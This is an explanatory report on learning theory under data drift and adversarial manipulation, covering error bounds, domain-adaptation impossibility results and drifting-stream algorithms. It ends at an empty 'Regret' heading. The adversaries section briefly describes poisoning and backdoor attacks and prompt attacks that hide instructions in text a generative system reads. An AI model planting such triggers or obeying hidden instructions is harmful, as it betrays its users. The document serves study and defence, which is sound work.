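# Machine Learning Under Data Drift and Adversarial Manipulation

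## What standard machine learning assumes about its data and its users

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build a spam filter, an engineer collects messages that people have labelled as spam or legitimate, and runs an algorithm that searches for a rule that reproduces those labels. This rule, called a model, then sorts unlabelled mail. Banks use such models to flag fraud, security companies to recognise malicious software, and carmakers to read road signs.

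People trust such a model because it did well on a sample of old data, and they infer that it should do about as well on new data. Statisticians and computer scientists have made this inference exact. It requires that the new data come from the same source as the old and that nobody choose them to make the model fail. Ordinary use violates both conditions. This year's mail differs from last year's, and spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters. Researchers in distribution shift and adversarial machine learning study how much of the inference still holds without these conditions, and what must be given up to preserve it.

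### Training and testing

Supervised learning means learning from inputs that come with the right answers. The input x might be an email, represented as a list of word counts, and the label y is the answer, here "spam" or "legitimate". Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* describes this setting with three components. A generator draws inputs independently from a fixed but unknown probability distribution P(x). A supervisor labels each input according to a conditional distribution P(y|x), also fixed and unknown. The learning machine can implement a set of functions f(x, w), one for each setting w of its adjustable parameters, and training means choosing one of them.

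To choose, one needs a measure of failure. A loss function L(y, f(x, w)) gives the cost of answering f(x, w) when the correct label is y; in classification the usual choice is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The quantity that matters is the risk R(w), the average loss over everything the generator and the supervisor could produce. With the 0-or-1 loss it is simply the probability of error. Nobody can compute R(w), because nobody knows the distribution. Training therefore puts in its place the average loss on the n examples at hand,

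E(w) = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ, w)),

and looks for the w that makes E(w) smallest. Vapnik's name for this is empirical risk minimisation. Least squares and maximum likelihood are both instances of it, and Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, treat all supervised learning algorithms as empirical risk minimisation with different loss functions.

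A flexible enough model can achieve a low error on its training examples by memorising them, so engineers hold back part of the labelled data from training and measure the finished model's error on it. Vapnik reports such a test on handwritten and printed digits from a US postal database, with 9,709 examples for training and 2,007 for testing. A five-layer neural network trained by plain empirical risk minimisation misread 5.1% of the test digits, the best later method misread 3.3%, and people misread about 2.5%. Applying these figures to the envelopes a post office will scan next year assumes that the new digits will resemble those in the database.

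### The i.i.d. assumption and the reason for it

Standard machine learning assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that the same distribution produces every example in training, testing and use. "Independent" means that one example gives no information about the next to someone who already knows the distribution.

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) uses an urn to illustrate what can be guaranteed when data come from a fixed distribution. The urn holds a very large number of marbles of S types, in unknown proportions. Someone wants to draw a sample and have a probability above 99% that any types missing from it together make up less than 1% of the urn. Valiant proves that 200 × (S + ln 100) random draws are enough, whatever the proportions. For ten types, that is about 2,900 draws. The guarantee requires the urn to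 stay the same. If somebody adds marbles of an eleventh type after the draw, the sample contains no information about them.

Valiant's theory of learning assumes that examples come from a fixed but arbitrary distribution. The learner must find, in a feasible amount of computing time, a rule that very probably agrees with the true one on almost all examples drawn from that distribution. This model later became known as "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. Kearns, Li and colleagues explain in *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning* that earlier statistical methods could also find approximate rules, but only by assuming input distributions of a particular form. Valiant's model makes no assumption about the distribution "except that it is time-invariant". *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey of efficient algorithms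 in this tradition, still uses the customary term "distribution-free" for Valiant's framework, which is easy to misread as "free of assumptions about the distribution".

The two qualifiers in "probably approximately correct" allow for different kinds of failure. Kearns and colleagues imagine a program that learns to recognise lions from a list of attributes. The training sample may miss a few midget lions, so that the program wrongly requires a lion to be large. "Approximately" allows for this error, which stays below a tolerance ε because such lions are rare. The sample may also, by very bad luck, consist only of lions that can walk on two legs, in which case the rule is badly wrong. "Probably" allows for this, because the chance of such a misleading sample stays below a second tolerance, δ. With more examples, both tolerances can be made smaller.

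These assumptions are reasonable as long as the examples arise naturally. Valiant acknowledged that teacher and learner need to agree only on the overwhelming majority of natural inputs, and that their behaviour on unnatural ones "is irrelevant". That is sensible in a theory of how robots might teach each other to recognise elephants, which is Valiant's example, but much less so for a program whose opponents will look for exactly those unnatural inputs. Papernot and colleagues point out that the PAC guarantee covers only the average loss, so a model can be wrong throughout the regions where data rarely fall and still score well. It can even be 100% accurate and wrong on many inputs whose probability is zero.

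### What a test score proves

Suppose an engineer has finished a spam filter and will not change it again. The filter errs on 500 of 10,000 test messages, or 5%. Its true error rate, over all the mail that the same distribution could produce, is probably a little different. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits the difference. For n independent tests, the probability that the observed rate lies t or more away from the true rate is at most

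2 exp(−2nt²).

Setting this to 0.05 and solving for t gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n), which is 0.0136 for n = 10,000. With 95% confidence, the true error is therefore within about 1.4 percentage points of 5%, or between 3.6% and 6.4%. The i.i.d. assumption is very attractive because this calculation requires no knowledge of email, language or how the filter works.

The assumption that examples are independent matters as much as the assumption that they come from the same distribution. If the 10,000 messages were 100 mass mailings of 100 identical copies each, the filter would classify every copy of a mailing the same way. The test would then contain only 100 independent results, and the margin would grow from 1.4 points to 13.6.

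Hoeffding's inequality also requires the filter to be fixed before the data are seen. An engineer who tries a million filters on the same messages and keeps the best one has selected partly for luck, so the inequality for a single filter no longer applies to the winner. Training makes the same kind of selection, so to say anything about its result from the training data, one needs a bound that holds for every candidate at once. Vapnik stresses that this property, uniform convergence of the observed error to the true error over the whole set of functions, is necessary and sufficient for empirical risk minimisation to approach the best achievable risk as the data grow.

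The amount of data this requires depends on how rich the set of candidates is. The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number d such that the candidates can label some set of d points in all 2ᵈ possible ways.

The simplest case is a threshold on a line, which labels every number at or above some cut-off "yes" and every number below it "no". A threshold can give a single point either label, but no threshold labels the smaller of two points "yes" and the larger "no", so the VC dimension of thresholds is 1. An interval rule labels points inside some stretch of the line "yes" and points outside it "no". Intervals can label two points in all four ways, by covering both, either one or neither. With three points, no interval covers the outer two without also covering the middle one, so the VC dimension of intervals is 2. Linear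 rules add up weighted features and compare the total with a cut-off. Vapnik gives their VC dimension as k + 1, where k is the number of features.

Vapnik's bound then has the following form. With probability at least 1 − η, every rule in the set satisfies

true error < training error + √( (d(ln(2n/d) + 1) − ln η) / n ).

For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the added term is 3.7 percentage points for thresholds and 4.8 for intervals. For a linear rule on 100 word counts (d = 101), it is 25 points. Richer sets of rules can fit more patterns, so they need more data before a good fit is evidence that a rule will work on new examples. Blumer and colleagues (1989) used the methods of Vapnik and Chervonenkis to extend Valiant's model to concepts that are regions of ordinary n-dimensional space. Like Valiant's result about the urn, the bound is the same for every distribution but holds only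 if the distribution does not change.

### The same filter after the mail changes

Some months after the filter with the 5% test error goes into service, 10% of incoming mail is of a new kind, on which the filter errs 60% of the time. It still errs 5% of the time on the other 90%. Its total error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%, about twice the test error and far outside the interval from 3.6% to 6.4%. A larger test set would not have helped, because more messages from the old distribution would only have narrowed the interval around the old error rate.

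A sender who wants to evade the filter can raise its error even further by trying variations on a message until one gets through, then sending only that one. The filter is then wrong about all of that sender's new mail, however low its average error was. If this sender accounts for a fifth of all mail and the filter's error on the rest is 5%, the total error rises to 24%. A more abstract version of this strategy is an obstacle to any general theory of learning without the i.i.d. assumption.

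Neither case refutes Hoeffding's inequality, which is a theorem, because in both cases its premise was false. Papernot and colleagues explain that the usual procedure of training and testing relies on the premise that both sets of data come from one distribution and, more importantly, that the model will face that distribution in deployment. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, judge that this premise fails in most cases, because it is extremely difficult to assemble a finite training set that represents the inputs a system will meet. The usual symptom is a model that does well in development and badly in use, which engineers call train-serving skew.

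### How data can change

"The distribution changed" covers several different events, and they call for different remedies. A distribution over inputs and labels together, P(x, y), factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y).

On the left, the input comes first and then receives a label, while on the right, the label comes first and determines what kind of input is likely. Each type of shift is defined by which factor changes and which stays the same.

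In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. For example, a firm opens an office in Brazil and begins to receive mail in Portuguese. The probability that a given message is spam stays the same, but the firm's spam filter now receives many messages unlike those it was trained on.

Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays constant. If spammers double their output without changing their texts, for example, only the proportions of spam and legitimate mail change. Suppose a word occurs in 40% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail. When spam makes up 20% of all mail, a message containing the word has a 67% probability of being spam. When spam rises to half of all mail, the probability rises to 89%. A filter that still uses the old probability will let too much spam through.

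Under concept drift, P(y|x) itself changes over time. For example, when someone unsubscribes from a shop's weekly newsletter, the correct label for the same text changes from legitimate to unwanted.

These categories overlap. In the example of the word, a change in the frequency of spam altered the probability of a label for a given input, which is what concept drift means. Under pure label shift, however, the whole change follows from the new label proportions, so anyone who knows them can correct each prediction with Bayes' rule. That correction doesn't work for concept drift in general. Concept drift is also harder to detect than covariate shift, which an operator can find by examining the inputs without any correct labels. When concept drift leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, only new labels will reveal it. In real systems, several factors usually change together.

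Shift can also be present from the first day a model is used. Ben Braiek and Khomh mention differences between patient groups and between hospitals' imaging devices, either of which can make the data in use differ from the training data. Shift that happens over time is called "drift".

### Adversaries and threat models

The i.i.d. assumption implicitly excludes adversaries. If one fixed distribution produces all the data, then nobody is tampering with the training examples or designing inputs to exploit the model's weaknesses. Papernot and colleagues trace most attacks to an adversary changing the distribution, either in training or in use.

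The standard vocabulary for such attacks comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The latest final edition of its taxonomy, AI 100-2, is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Its most relevant division here is by the stage at which an attack occurs. In evasion, the attacker alters an input after training so that the finished model gets it wrong. For example, small changes to a stop sign can make a vision system read it as a speed limit sign. Poisoning makes the model itself faulty during training, when the attacker inserts or alters training examples or tampers with the model's parameters directly. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to work on computer-worm detection in 2006 and on spam filters in 2008. A backdoor attack combines the two stages. The attacker plants a pattern in some training examples and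 later adds the same pattern to an input to trigger the error.

Judging how dangerous an attacker is requires not only the stage of the attack but also a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues sort goals into three groups: making a system unavailable, violating its integrity by forcing wrong outputs, and extracting private information. The third is outside the subject of this report because it does not aim to cause errors. The capabilities they list are control over the training data, the model, the inputs at the time of use and the source code, and the ability to submit queries and see the answers. They also record whether an attacker can choose the labels of poisoned examples, since some attacks succeed even when every label is correct. Knowledge ranges from white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the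 system, to black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what queries reveal. White-box attackers are rarer in practice, but researchers study them because a defence that withstands the best-informed attacker should withstand the others.

The spammer who tries variations until one gets through is a black-box attacker with query access and control over the inputs, whose goal is an integrity violation by evasion. Another spammer might open several hundred accounts and click "not spam" on their own messages, knowing that the provider trains on such clicks. This spammer has the same goal but uses poisoning, which a defence that checks incoming mail for suspicious alterations will not stop. A claim that a model is "robust" therefore means little until someone states the threat model. Ben Braiek and Khomh's definition of robustness requires similar precision even when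 there is no adversary, because one must specify the range of changes to the input data and how much performance loss the user will tolerate.

Vassilev and colleagues use a separate taxonomy for attacks on systems that generate text or images. It keeps poisoning and adds attacks made through the prompt, either directly or by hiding instructions in material the system will read. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft successor, open for comment until 18 December, that focuses on agentic systems, which take actions as well as produce answers. The draft indexes attacks on these systems separately but still classifies attacks by stage, goal, capability and knowledge.

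### Guarantees and other evidence

In learning theory, a guarantee is a proved bound on error that holds whenever its stated assumptions hold. The interval for the spam filter and Vapnik's bound are both guarantees. Whether a guarantee applies to a real system depends on whether the system meets its assumptions, so a guarantee with weaker assumptions covers more of the systems that people run. Weakening the assumptions usually means accepting a looser bound, using more data or computation, or letting the model abstain, which means declining to answer on some inputs.

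Most deployed machine-learning systems have no guarantee of security against attack. Vassilev and colleagues contrast this with cryptography, where designers can often prove a scheme secure under stated conditions. No comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and many defences were adopted because they appear to work, which leaves them exposed to new attacks.

Evidence about what happens when the i.i.d. assumption doesn't hold comes in three kinds. Mathematical results establish what is possible and impossible under exact conditions, but not whether a given bank or hospital meets those conditions. In controlled experiments, researchers train a model on older data and test it on newer data, or attack a defended model and count the errors. These experiments measure the size of the effects, but only for the data sets and attacks the researchers chose. Records and surveys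 of systems in use come closest to answering operators' questions, but they are also the least complete, because operators can record only the failures that somebody noticed and have little reason to publish them.

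## What theory rules out once the assumptions are dropped

Without assumptions about how new data relate to the training data, no learning algorithm can guarantee low error on whatever data arrive next. For any training set, suppose two worlds agree on every training example but give opposite labels to each new input outside that set. Any algorithm receives the same data in both worlds, so it produces the same model, and every answer that is right in one world is wrong in the other. The model's error rates on the new inputs in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more, which is no better than random guessing.

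Standard theory avoids this by assuming that the true rule belongs to a class of low VC dimension, so that the labels of the training examples determine the labels of most other inputs. Suppose a spam filter looks only at the number of links per thousand words, and the true rule is a threshold (VC dimension 1). Every training message with a value up to 4.9 is legitimate, every one from 5.1 upwards is spam, and none falls in between, so the true threshold lies somewhere in that gap. If new mail comes from the old distribution, the exact threshold hardly matters, because a gap in a large sample very probably contains little of the mail. But if new mail may come from any distribution, every message may have a value of exactly 5, and the filter will then classify either all of them correctly or none.

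*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons why learning with arbitrary test examples is impossible. First, inputs far from all the training data may carry no information about their labels. A system trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss abnormalities due to COVID-19 because its training data contained none. Second, an adversary can repeat any single error, even one on an input that closely resembles the training data. A spammer, for example, can send only the message that got through. Errors can also repeat without an adversary, since scans of a new disease may each look normal on their own but lie close together in a region where the model is wrong.

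Any guarantee for changed data must therefore restrict something. The obvious candidate is the size of the change.

### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

Researchers call the task of training on one distribution and predicting on another "domain adaptation". The training distribution is the source and the new one is the target. In the usual setting, the learner has labelled examples from the source and only unlabelled inputs from the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every classifier h in a class H satisfies

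target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d + λ.

The divergence d measures how much the source and target input distributions differ, counting only differences that change how often two classifiers in H disagree. Each pair of classifiers in H disagrees on some share of inputs under the source and some share under the target, and d is twice the largest gap between these two shares across all pairs.

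The last term, λ, is the source error plus the target error of h*, the classifier in H that minimizes this sum.

The bound follows from adding three inequalities. First, the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the share of target inputs on which h and h* disagree. Second, that share exceeds the corresponding share of source inputs by at most ½ d. Third, h and h* can disagree on a source input only if one of them is wrong, so the source share is at most the sum of their source errors.

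The earlier filter that counts links gives a numerical example. Old mail is spread evenly over values from 0 to 10, and the true cut-off is 5. Training has produced a cut-off of 5.3, so the filter misclassifies 3% of old mail. New mail is spread evenly from 2 to 12. Two thresholds disagree on the stretch between them, so ½ d is the largest difference between the shares of old and new mail in any one stretch. The stretch from 0 to 2 holds 20% of the old mail and none of the new, and no stretch has a larger difference, so ½ d is 0.2. We can compare the case where the true cut-off for new mail is still 5 with the case where it has moved to 9.

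| | Cut-off still 5 | Cut-off now 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 3% | 3% |
| ½ d | 20% | 20% |
| λ | 0% | 40% |
| Bound on target error | 23% | 63% |
| Actual target error | 3% | 37% |

The operator can measure the first two rows, and they are identical. Only λ distinguishes a harmless change from a disastrous one. Because λ includes an error rate on the target, the operator cannot check it without target labels, however much unlabelled mail they collect. Ben-David and colleagues say that λ will be small when adaptation makes sense, but this is an assumption about the task.

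The bound is also loose, as the first column shows. *A More Unified Theory of Transfer Learning* (2024) uses a more direct quantity, the worst target error among all classifiers whose source error is below a given level. In this example, the classifiers with a source error of at most 3% have cut-offs between 4.7 and 5.3. Their worst target error is 3% in the first world and 43% in the second. This is a much better description, but it too depends on the target labels.

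Even the measurable part can be hard to estimate. One can estimate a divergence of this kind by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. With 10,000 unlabelled messages each from the old and new data and 95% confidence, the theorem's allowance for sampling error adds 19 percentage points for thresholds. With a million of each, it adds about 2. For richer classes, the obstacle is computation. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, note that computing such distances takes exponential time in general, even for linear rules.

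### Importance weighting and where it fails

Because covariate shift leaves the correct labels unchanged, it seems that one should be able to correct for it instead of merely bounding its effect. The standard method is importance weighting, which *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) traces to work by Shimodaira in 2000 and describes as widely adopted. If P(x) is the probability of an input in the training distribution and Q(x) its probability in the new one, each training example receives the weight

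w(x) = Q(x)/P(x).

An input that is three times as common in the new data as in the old gets a weight of three. If P is the old distribution and Q is the new one, the weight is Q(x)/P(x). Because P(x) × Q(x)/P(x) = Q(x), a weighted average over the old distribution equals a plain average over the new one, so the correction is exact on average.

At the firm that opened an office in Brazil, Portuguese messages made up 1% of the training mail and make up half of the new mail, while the mix of messages within each language has stayed the same. A Portuguese training message therefore gets the weight 0.5/0.01 = 50, and any other message gets 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505. If the filter errs on 40% of Portuguese mail and 5% of the rest, its unweighted error on the old mail is 5.35%. Its weighted error is 0.01 × 50 × 40% + 0.99 × 0.505 × 5% = 22.5%, which equals its error on the new mail.

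The drawback is that half of the result now depends on very few messages. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) analyses a family of regression methods whose error falls with n/B instead of n when no weight exceeds B. By that measure, the firm's 10,000 labelled messages are equivalent to about 200.

If Portuguese mail is instead one message in 10,000 of the training distribution, its weight rises to 5,000. A training set of 10,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no Portuguese message, in which case the weighted error is 2.5%. If it contains exactly one, the estimate is 2.5% when the filter gets that message right and 52.5% when it gets it wrong. The true error is still 22.5%. The estimates average to that figure over all the training sets the firm might have drawn, but the firm has only one training set.

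If the training distribution contains no Portuguese, P(x) is zero for a Portuguese input, so the weight is undefined and there is no training example to apply it to. This is the same obstacle as the distant input, and weighting cannot remove it. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) states that, in general, either the source and target inputs must overlap or the learner must know the mathematical form of the labelling rule. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) proposes a bound based on how well the source covers the target, and argues that penalising every difference between the two densities is often wasteful.

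Even a simple shift in one feature can produce weights with no upper limit. If the feature follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in training, and the mean later moves to 1, the weight is exp(x − ½), which is 12 at x = 3, 90 at x = 5, and keeps growing with x. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) finds unbounded ratios "quite common", although most earlier theory assumed a bound. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the work without a bound assumes the ratio is known exactly. In practice it has to be estimated from samples, and *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) points out that a popular way of doing this gives results that vary greatly from sample to sample when the weights are unbounded. Capping the weights makes the estimate more stable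 but biases it, because the capped examples are the ones that represent the new data.

### The impossibility theorems

The bound above applies even to an algorithm that ignores the target data. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that an algorithm that studies the unlabelled target inputs before choosing its model still needs both a small divergence and a small λ, even under covariate shift.

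One theorem keeps the assumption that divergence is small but drops the assumption that λ is small. Let the training inputs be the odd numbers from 1 to 1,999, all labelled "no", and let the new inputs be the even numbers from 2 to 2,000. Any interval contains almost the same share of each set, so for thresholds ½ d is only 0.1%. Covariate shift also holds, because no number occurs in both sets and so no label has changed. Yet the correct label of every even number may be "yes". If it is, λ is 99.9%, and a learner that has good reason to answer "no", having seen 1,000 examples of "no" spread evenly among the new inputs, is wrong every time.

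The general result holds for every sample size. For any class of finite VC dimension on an infinite set of inputs, there are two input distributions with arbitrarily small divergence such that, for every learner, some labelling gives a target error of at least 50% with probability at least one half. The example keeps the two sets of inputs apart, but Ben-David and colleagues note that one can give every number a very small probability under both distributions without changing the outcome.

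The companion theorem concerns small λ without small divergence, and it grows out of the following example. On the filter's scale of 0 to 10 links, suppose old mail is legitimate up to 7, spam from 7 to 9, and legitimate again above 9, where the newsletters are. All new mail lies above 9. Plain training picks the threshold with the fewest errors on old mail, which is 7, and so marks all the new mail as spam. Weighting discards everything below 9, which leaves only legitimate newsletters, so it classifies all the new mail correctly.

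Suppose instead that the new mail above 9 is spam. The labelled old mail and the unlabelled new mail look the same as before, but now the plain filter is always right and the weighted one is always wrong. The covariate shift assumption fails in this second case, so a defender of weighting could say that the method was misused. The theorem's proof avoids this objection by interleaving old and new inputs above 9 like the odd and even numbers. Both cases then satisfy covariate shift, and λ stays small in both.

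The earlier bound shows that small divergence and small λ are together enough for learning. Covariate shift cannot replace either condition, and it adds nothing to the worst-case guarantee when both hold. This is awkward because covariate shift is the assumption practitioners find easiest to defend.

### Hardness when the old data cover the new

These constructions depend on having little or no training data where the new data fall. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) finds that the problem remains hard without that feature. *Learning with non-Standard Supervision* (Urner, 2013) gives the full result. It assumes covariate shift and that every input is at least half as probable in the source as in the target, so no importance weight exceeds 2. The learner also knows that the correct labels of the target inputs are either all "yes" or all "no", so a single labelled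 target example would reveal which.

Without such an assumption, the learner needs a number of examples that grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs. Suppose the possible inputs are split at random into two equal halves, one labelled "yes" and the other "no". Training examples come from both halves, but new inputs come from only one, and the learner has to find out which. Since the split follows no pattern, an unlabelled new input is informative only if the same input also appears among the labelled training examples. The calculation is the same as in the birthday paradox, where a group of 23 people has about an even chance of including two with the same birthday. For N possible inputs and moderate demands on accuracy and confidence, the learner needs about √(0.69 N) labelled and unlabelled examples in total. If a message consists of 100 yes-or-no features, N is 2¹⁰⁰ and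 the learner needs about 940 trillion messages.

Exact importance weights would solve this problem immediately, because any training example with weight 2 has the label of the whole target. The only difficulty is learning the weights. Importance weighting requires estimating the ratio input by input, and Urner concludes that this takes prohibitively large samples.

Whether the learner can succeed also depends on what it knows about each distribution. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) gives a positive result: if every input is at least C times as probable in the source as in the target, then under covariate shift the target error is at most the source error divided by C. With C = ½, a model with 1% source error has at most 2% target error, and no target data are needed. This is consistent with the hardness result, where a simple rule describes only the target labels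 and the learner therefore cannot reach a low source error. The bound quickly becomes uninformative as C falls. For the firm with 1% Portuguese training mail, C is 1/50, so a source error of 5.35% gives a bound of 267%.

Real labels are smoother than a random split, since similar messages usually have the same label, but Urner shows that the required sample can still be very large. If inputs are points in a d-dimensional unit cube and any two with different labels are at least 1/L apart, the N in the formula becomes (L + 1)ᵈ. For L = 9 and 20 features, the formula still requires over 8 billion examples. Ben-David and Urner show that in some settings nearly all of these can be unlabelled target inputs, with a labelled sample no larger than the VC dimension would ordinarily require.

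### What worst cases say about practice

All these negative results have the form "for every learner there is a task on which it fails". They hold for any algorithm, model size or amount of computing power because they rest on what the data leave undetermined. A larger and more varied training set can help a great deal by changing the source distribution so that fewer new inputs are far from it.

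The theorems do not show how often such tasks occur. Real mail does not alternate between spam and legitimate like odd and even numbers, and the impossibility paper states that domain adaptation "clearly" works in practice. A hospital that moves a model to a new scanner may well see almost no loss in performance. But it cannot prove this beforehand from unlabelled scans alone, so its confidence has to come from knowledge of scanners and disease, or from checking some diagnoses. Ben-David lists the question of which assumptions make sense in practice as an open problem.

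*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) tries to measure how hard a particular problem is instead of assuming the worst case. It starts from a probability distribution over possible true classifiers, updates it on the labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, and computes how much uncertainty remains about the target labels. This uncertainty gives a lower bound on the error of any learner. In the example of the two cut-offs, the uncertainty would be large if a move from 5 to 9 were plausible beforehand, and small if experience had shown that cut-offs hardly ever move. That judgement of plausibility has to come from outside the data.

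### The ways out

Researchers can weaken the i.i.d. assumption in four ways that avoid these results. The first is to limit how much the distribution changes, for example by requiring small divergence and small λ, or by capping how far the distribution may move from one period to the next.

A second approach is to limit the adversary. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, studies attackers who may only perturb natural test inputs, and other work lets an attacker corrupt a small fraction of the training examples. A sender who may alter each message only slightly can no longer replace every message with the one that gets through. But real attackers need not respect the limit. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a study of explicit images online in which spammers got past detectors with conspicuous distortions, such as a large coloured rectangle over the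 picture.

The third is feedback, meaning correct labels for some of the new data. In the example of the two cut-offs, 100 labelled new messages give a margin of 13.6 points by Hoeffding's inequality, which is enough to tell an error of 3% from one of 37%. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues also train on source and target labels together, minimising α times the error on the target sample plus (1 − α) times the error on the source sample. The best α depends on the divergence and on the size of each sample. But when an adversary chooses the inputs one at a time, intervals on a line are not learnable even with immediate correction after every answer.

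The last option is to let the model abstain. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a learner with access to the unlabelled test inputs can keep its errors low on arbitrary new data while rarely abstaining on inputs like its training data. They cannot also guarantee few abstentions on the new data. If the firm's training mail contained no Portuguese, a cautious filter might abstain on every message from Brazil, and a person would have to read them.

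## Proved guarantees for data that change over time

The impossibility results concern a single jump from one distribution to another, with few or no labels afterwards. Many systems instead receive a stream of examples and get the correct labels later. A bank, for instance, scores each card payment immediately and finds out within weeks which ones its customers dispute. A learner in this position can keep retraining, and how well it can do depends on how the stream may change.

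### Slow drift

Suppose the distribution changes over time, but the probability of any event changes by at most Δ from one example to the next. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, trace the theory of this setting to Helmbold and Long in 1991 and Bartlett in 1992. The main idea is to train only on the last n examples and choose n well.

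If n is small, the classifier suffers from a small sample, which costs about √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension of the class. If n is large, much of the sample is stale. The oldest example comes from a distribution up to nΔ away from the current one, so a classifier's error rate over the window may differ from its current error rate by about nΔ. The sum

√(d/n) + nΔ

bounds, up to constant factors, how much worse the trained classifier does on current data than the best classifier in its class. With d = 10, Δ = 0.000001 and all constants set to one, three windows compare as follows.

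| Window n | Sampling, √(d/n) | Staleness, nΔ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 13,600 | 2.7% | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 10.0% | 11.0% |

Calculus gives the best window as n = (√d/2Δ)^(2/3), which is about 13,600 examples here. The error at that window is proportional to (dΔ)^(1/3), and Barve and Long showed in 1996 that no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor. Collecting more data can't lower the error below 4%, as it could with i.i.d. data, because a bigger archive only adds older examples. Halving the error would require drift eight times slower. If Δ were 0.001, the best window would shrink to 136 examples and the error would rise to 41%, making the guarantee nearly useless.

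The error floor is lower when some classifier in the class is exactly right at every moment, even if it is a different one each time. The floor drops because the sampling error is then only about d/n. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the optimal rate for this case as (dΔ)^(1/2). In the example, the best window is about 3,200 samples and the error is 0.6%.

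### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

The early methods need Δ to set n, but in practice nobody knows Δ. Estimating it directly is usually infeasible because each distribution in the sequence supplies only one example. Mazzetto and Upfal developed an algorithm that doesn't need Δ and instead tests whether a longer window would help. Their result answered an open question that Hanneke and Yang posed in 2019.

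The algorithm starts with the most recent example and keeps doubling the window. At each stage it compares the last r examples with the last 2r and looks for the classifier whose error rates on the two windows differ most. If that difference is no larger than chance could produce in samples of this size, the algorithm doubles r and repeats the comparison. Otherwise it stops and trains on the last r examples. To find the classifier, it flips the labels of the newer half of the 2r examples and runs ordinary training, since a classifier that fits the altered data well must be right about the older half and wrong about the original labels of the newer half.

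Neither decision can increase the error much. When the two windows agree, the larger sample reduces the error by more than the older examples' staleness adds. When they disagree by more than chance can explain, some distribution in the longer window is far from the current one, so the error from staleness in any longer window could be at least comparable to the sampling error at r. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the bound for the window one would choose knowing the drift in advance. If there has been no drift, the algorithm very probably uses more than half of the data, and its error is within a constant factor of the i.i.d. rate, apart from a negligible logarithmic term.

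The adaptive algorithm can also beat a method that is given Δ. Suppose the labels of two small groups of inputs flip back and forth, so that the distribution moves by Δ at every step but is never more than Δ from today's distribution. A learner given only Δ must allow for a total drift of nΔ over n steps, so it discards old data. The adaptive algorithm detects that the old data still fit and keeps them.

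The theorem guarantees a nearly optimal window, but every window is bad if the distribution jumped just before the latest example. Because the bound depends on the unknown drift, an operator can't use it to report an error rate. The theorem also requires independent examples, and the algorithm requires exact training, which is computationally infeasible for many hypothesis classes.

Several later papers loosen these restrictions. Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, replace the window with wavelets, which describe a sequence by the differences between neighbouring blocks of various lengths. Treating small differences as noise gives the same kind of guarantee from one training run, whereas the doubling method needs a number of runs that grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. More complex wavelets can also follow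 a steady trend, which a window can only average over. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) estimates the sampling error from the data, so its bound is tighter when the distribution is simple. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, give old examples less weight instead of discarding them, and their bounds cover dependent data, sudden breaks and neural networks.

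A second paper by Brock and Nagler, *Beyond Discrepancy* (2026), questions the standard measures of drift. If a sensor becomes noisier, the squared error of every predictor rises by the same amount. These measures then register a large change, although the best predictor has not changed and the old data are as useful as before. Measuring how much the best predictor changes instead gives bounds that can be much smaller.

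Requiring an algorithm to be efficient can increase its error. Ma and colleagues study linear rules when each label has a less than one-half chance of being wrong. With unlimited computing time, the extra error due to drift scales with Δ^(1/2). Their efficient algorithm, the first for drifting data with noisy labels, achieves Δ^(1/3), which is ten times larger when Δ = 0.000001. They also show that no efficient algorithm can do better if a standard conjecture about computational hardness is true.

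### Regret

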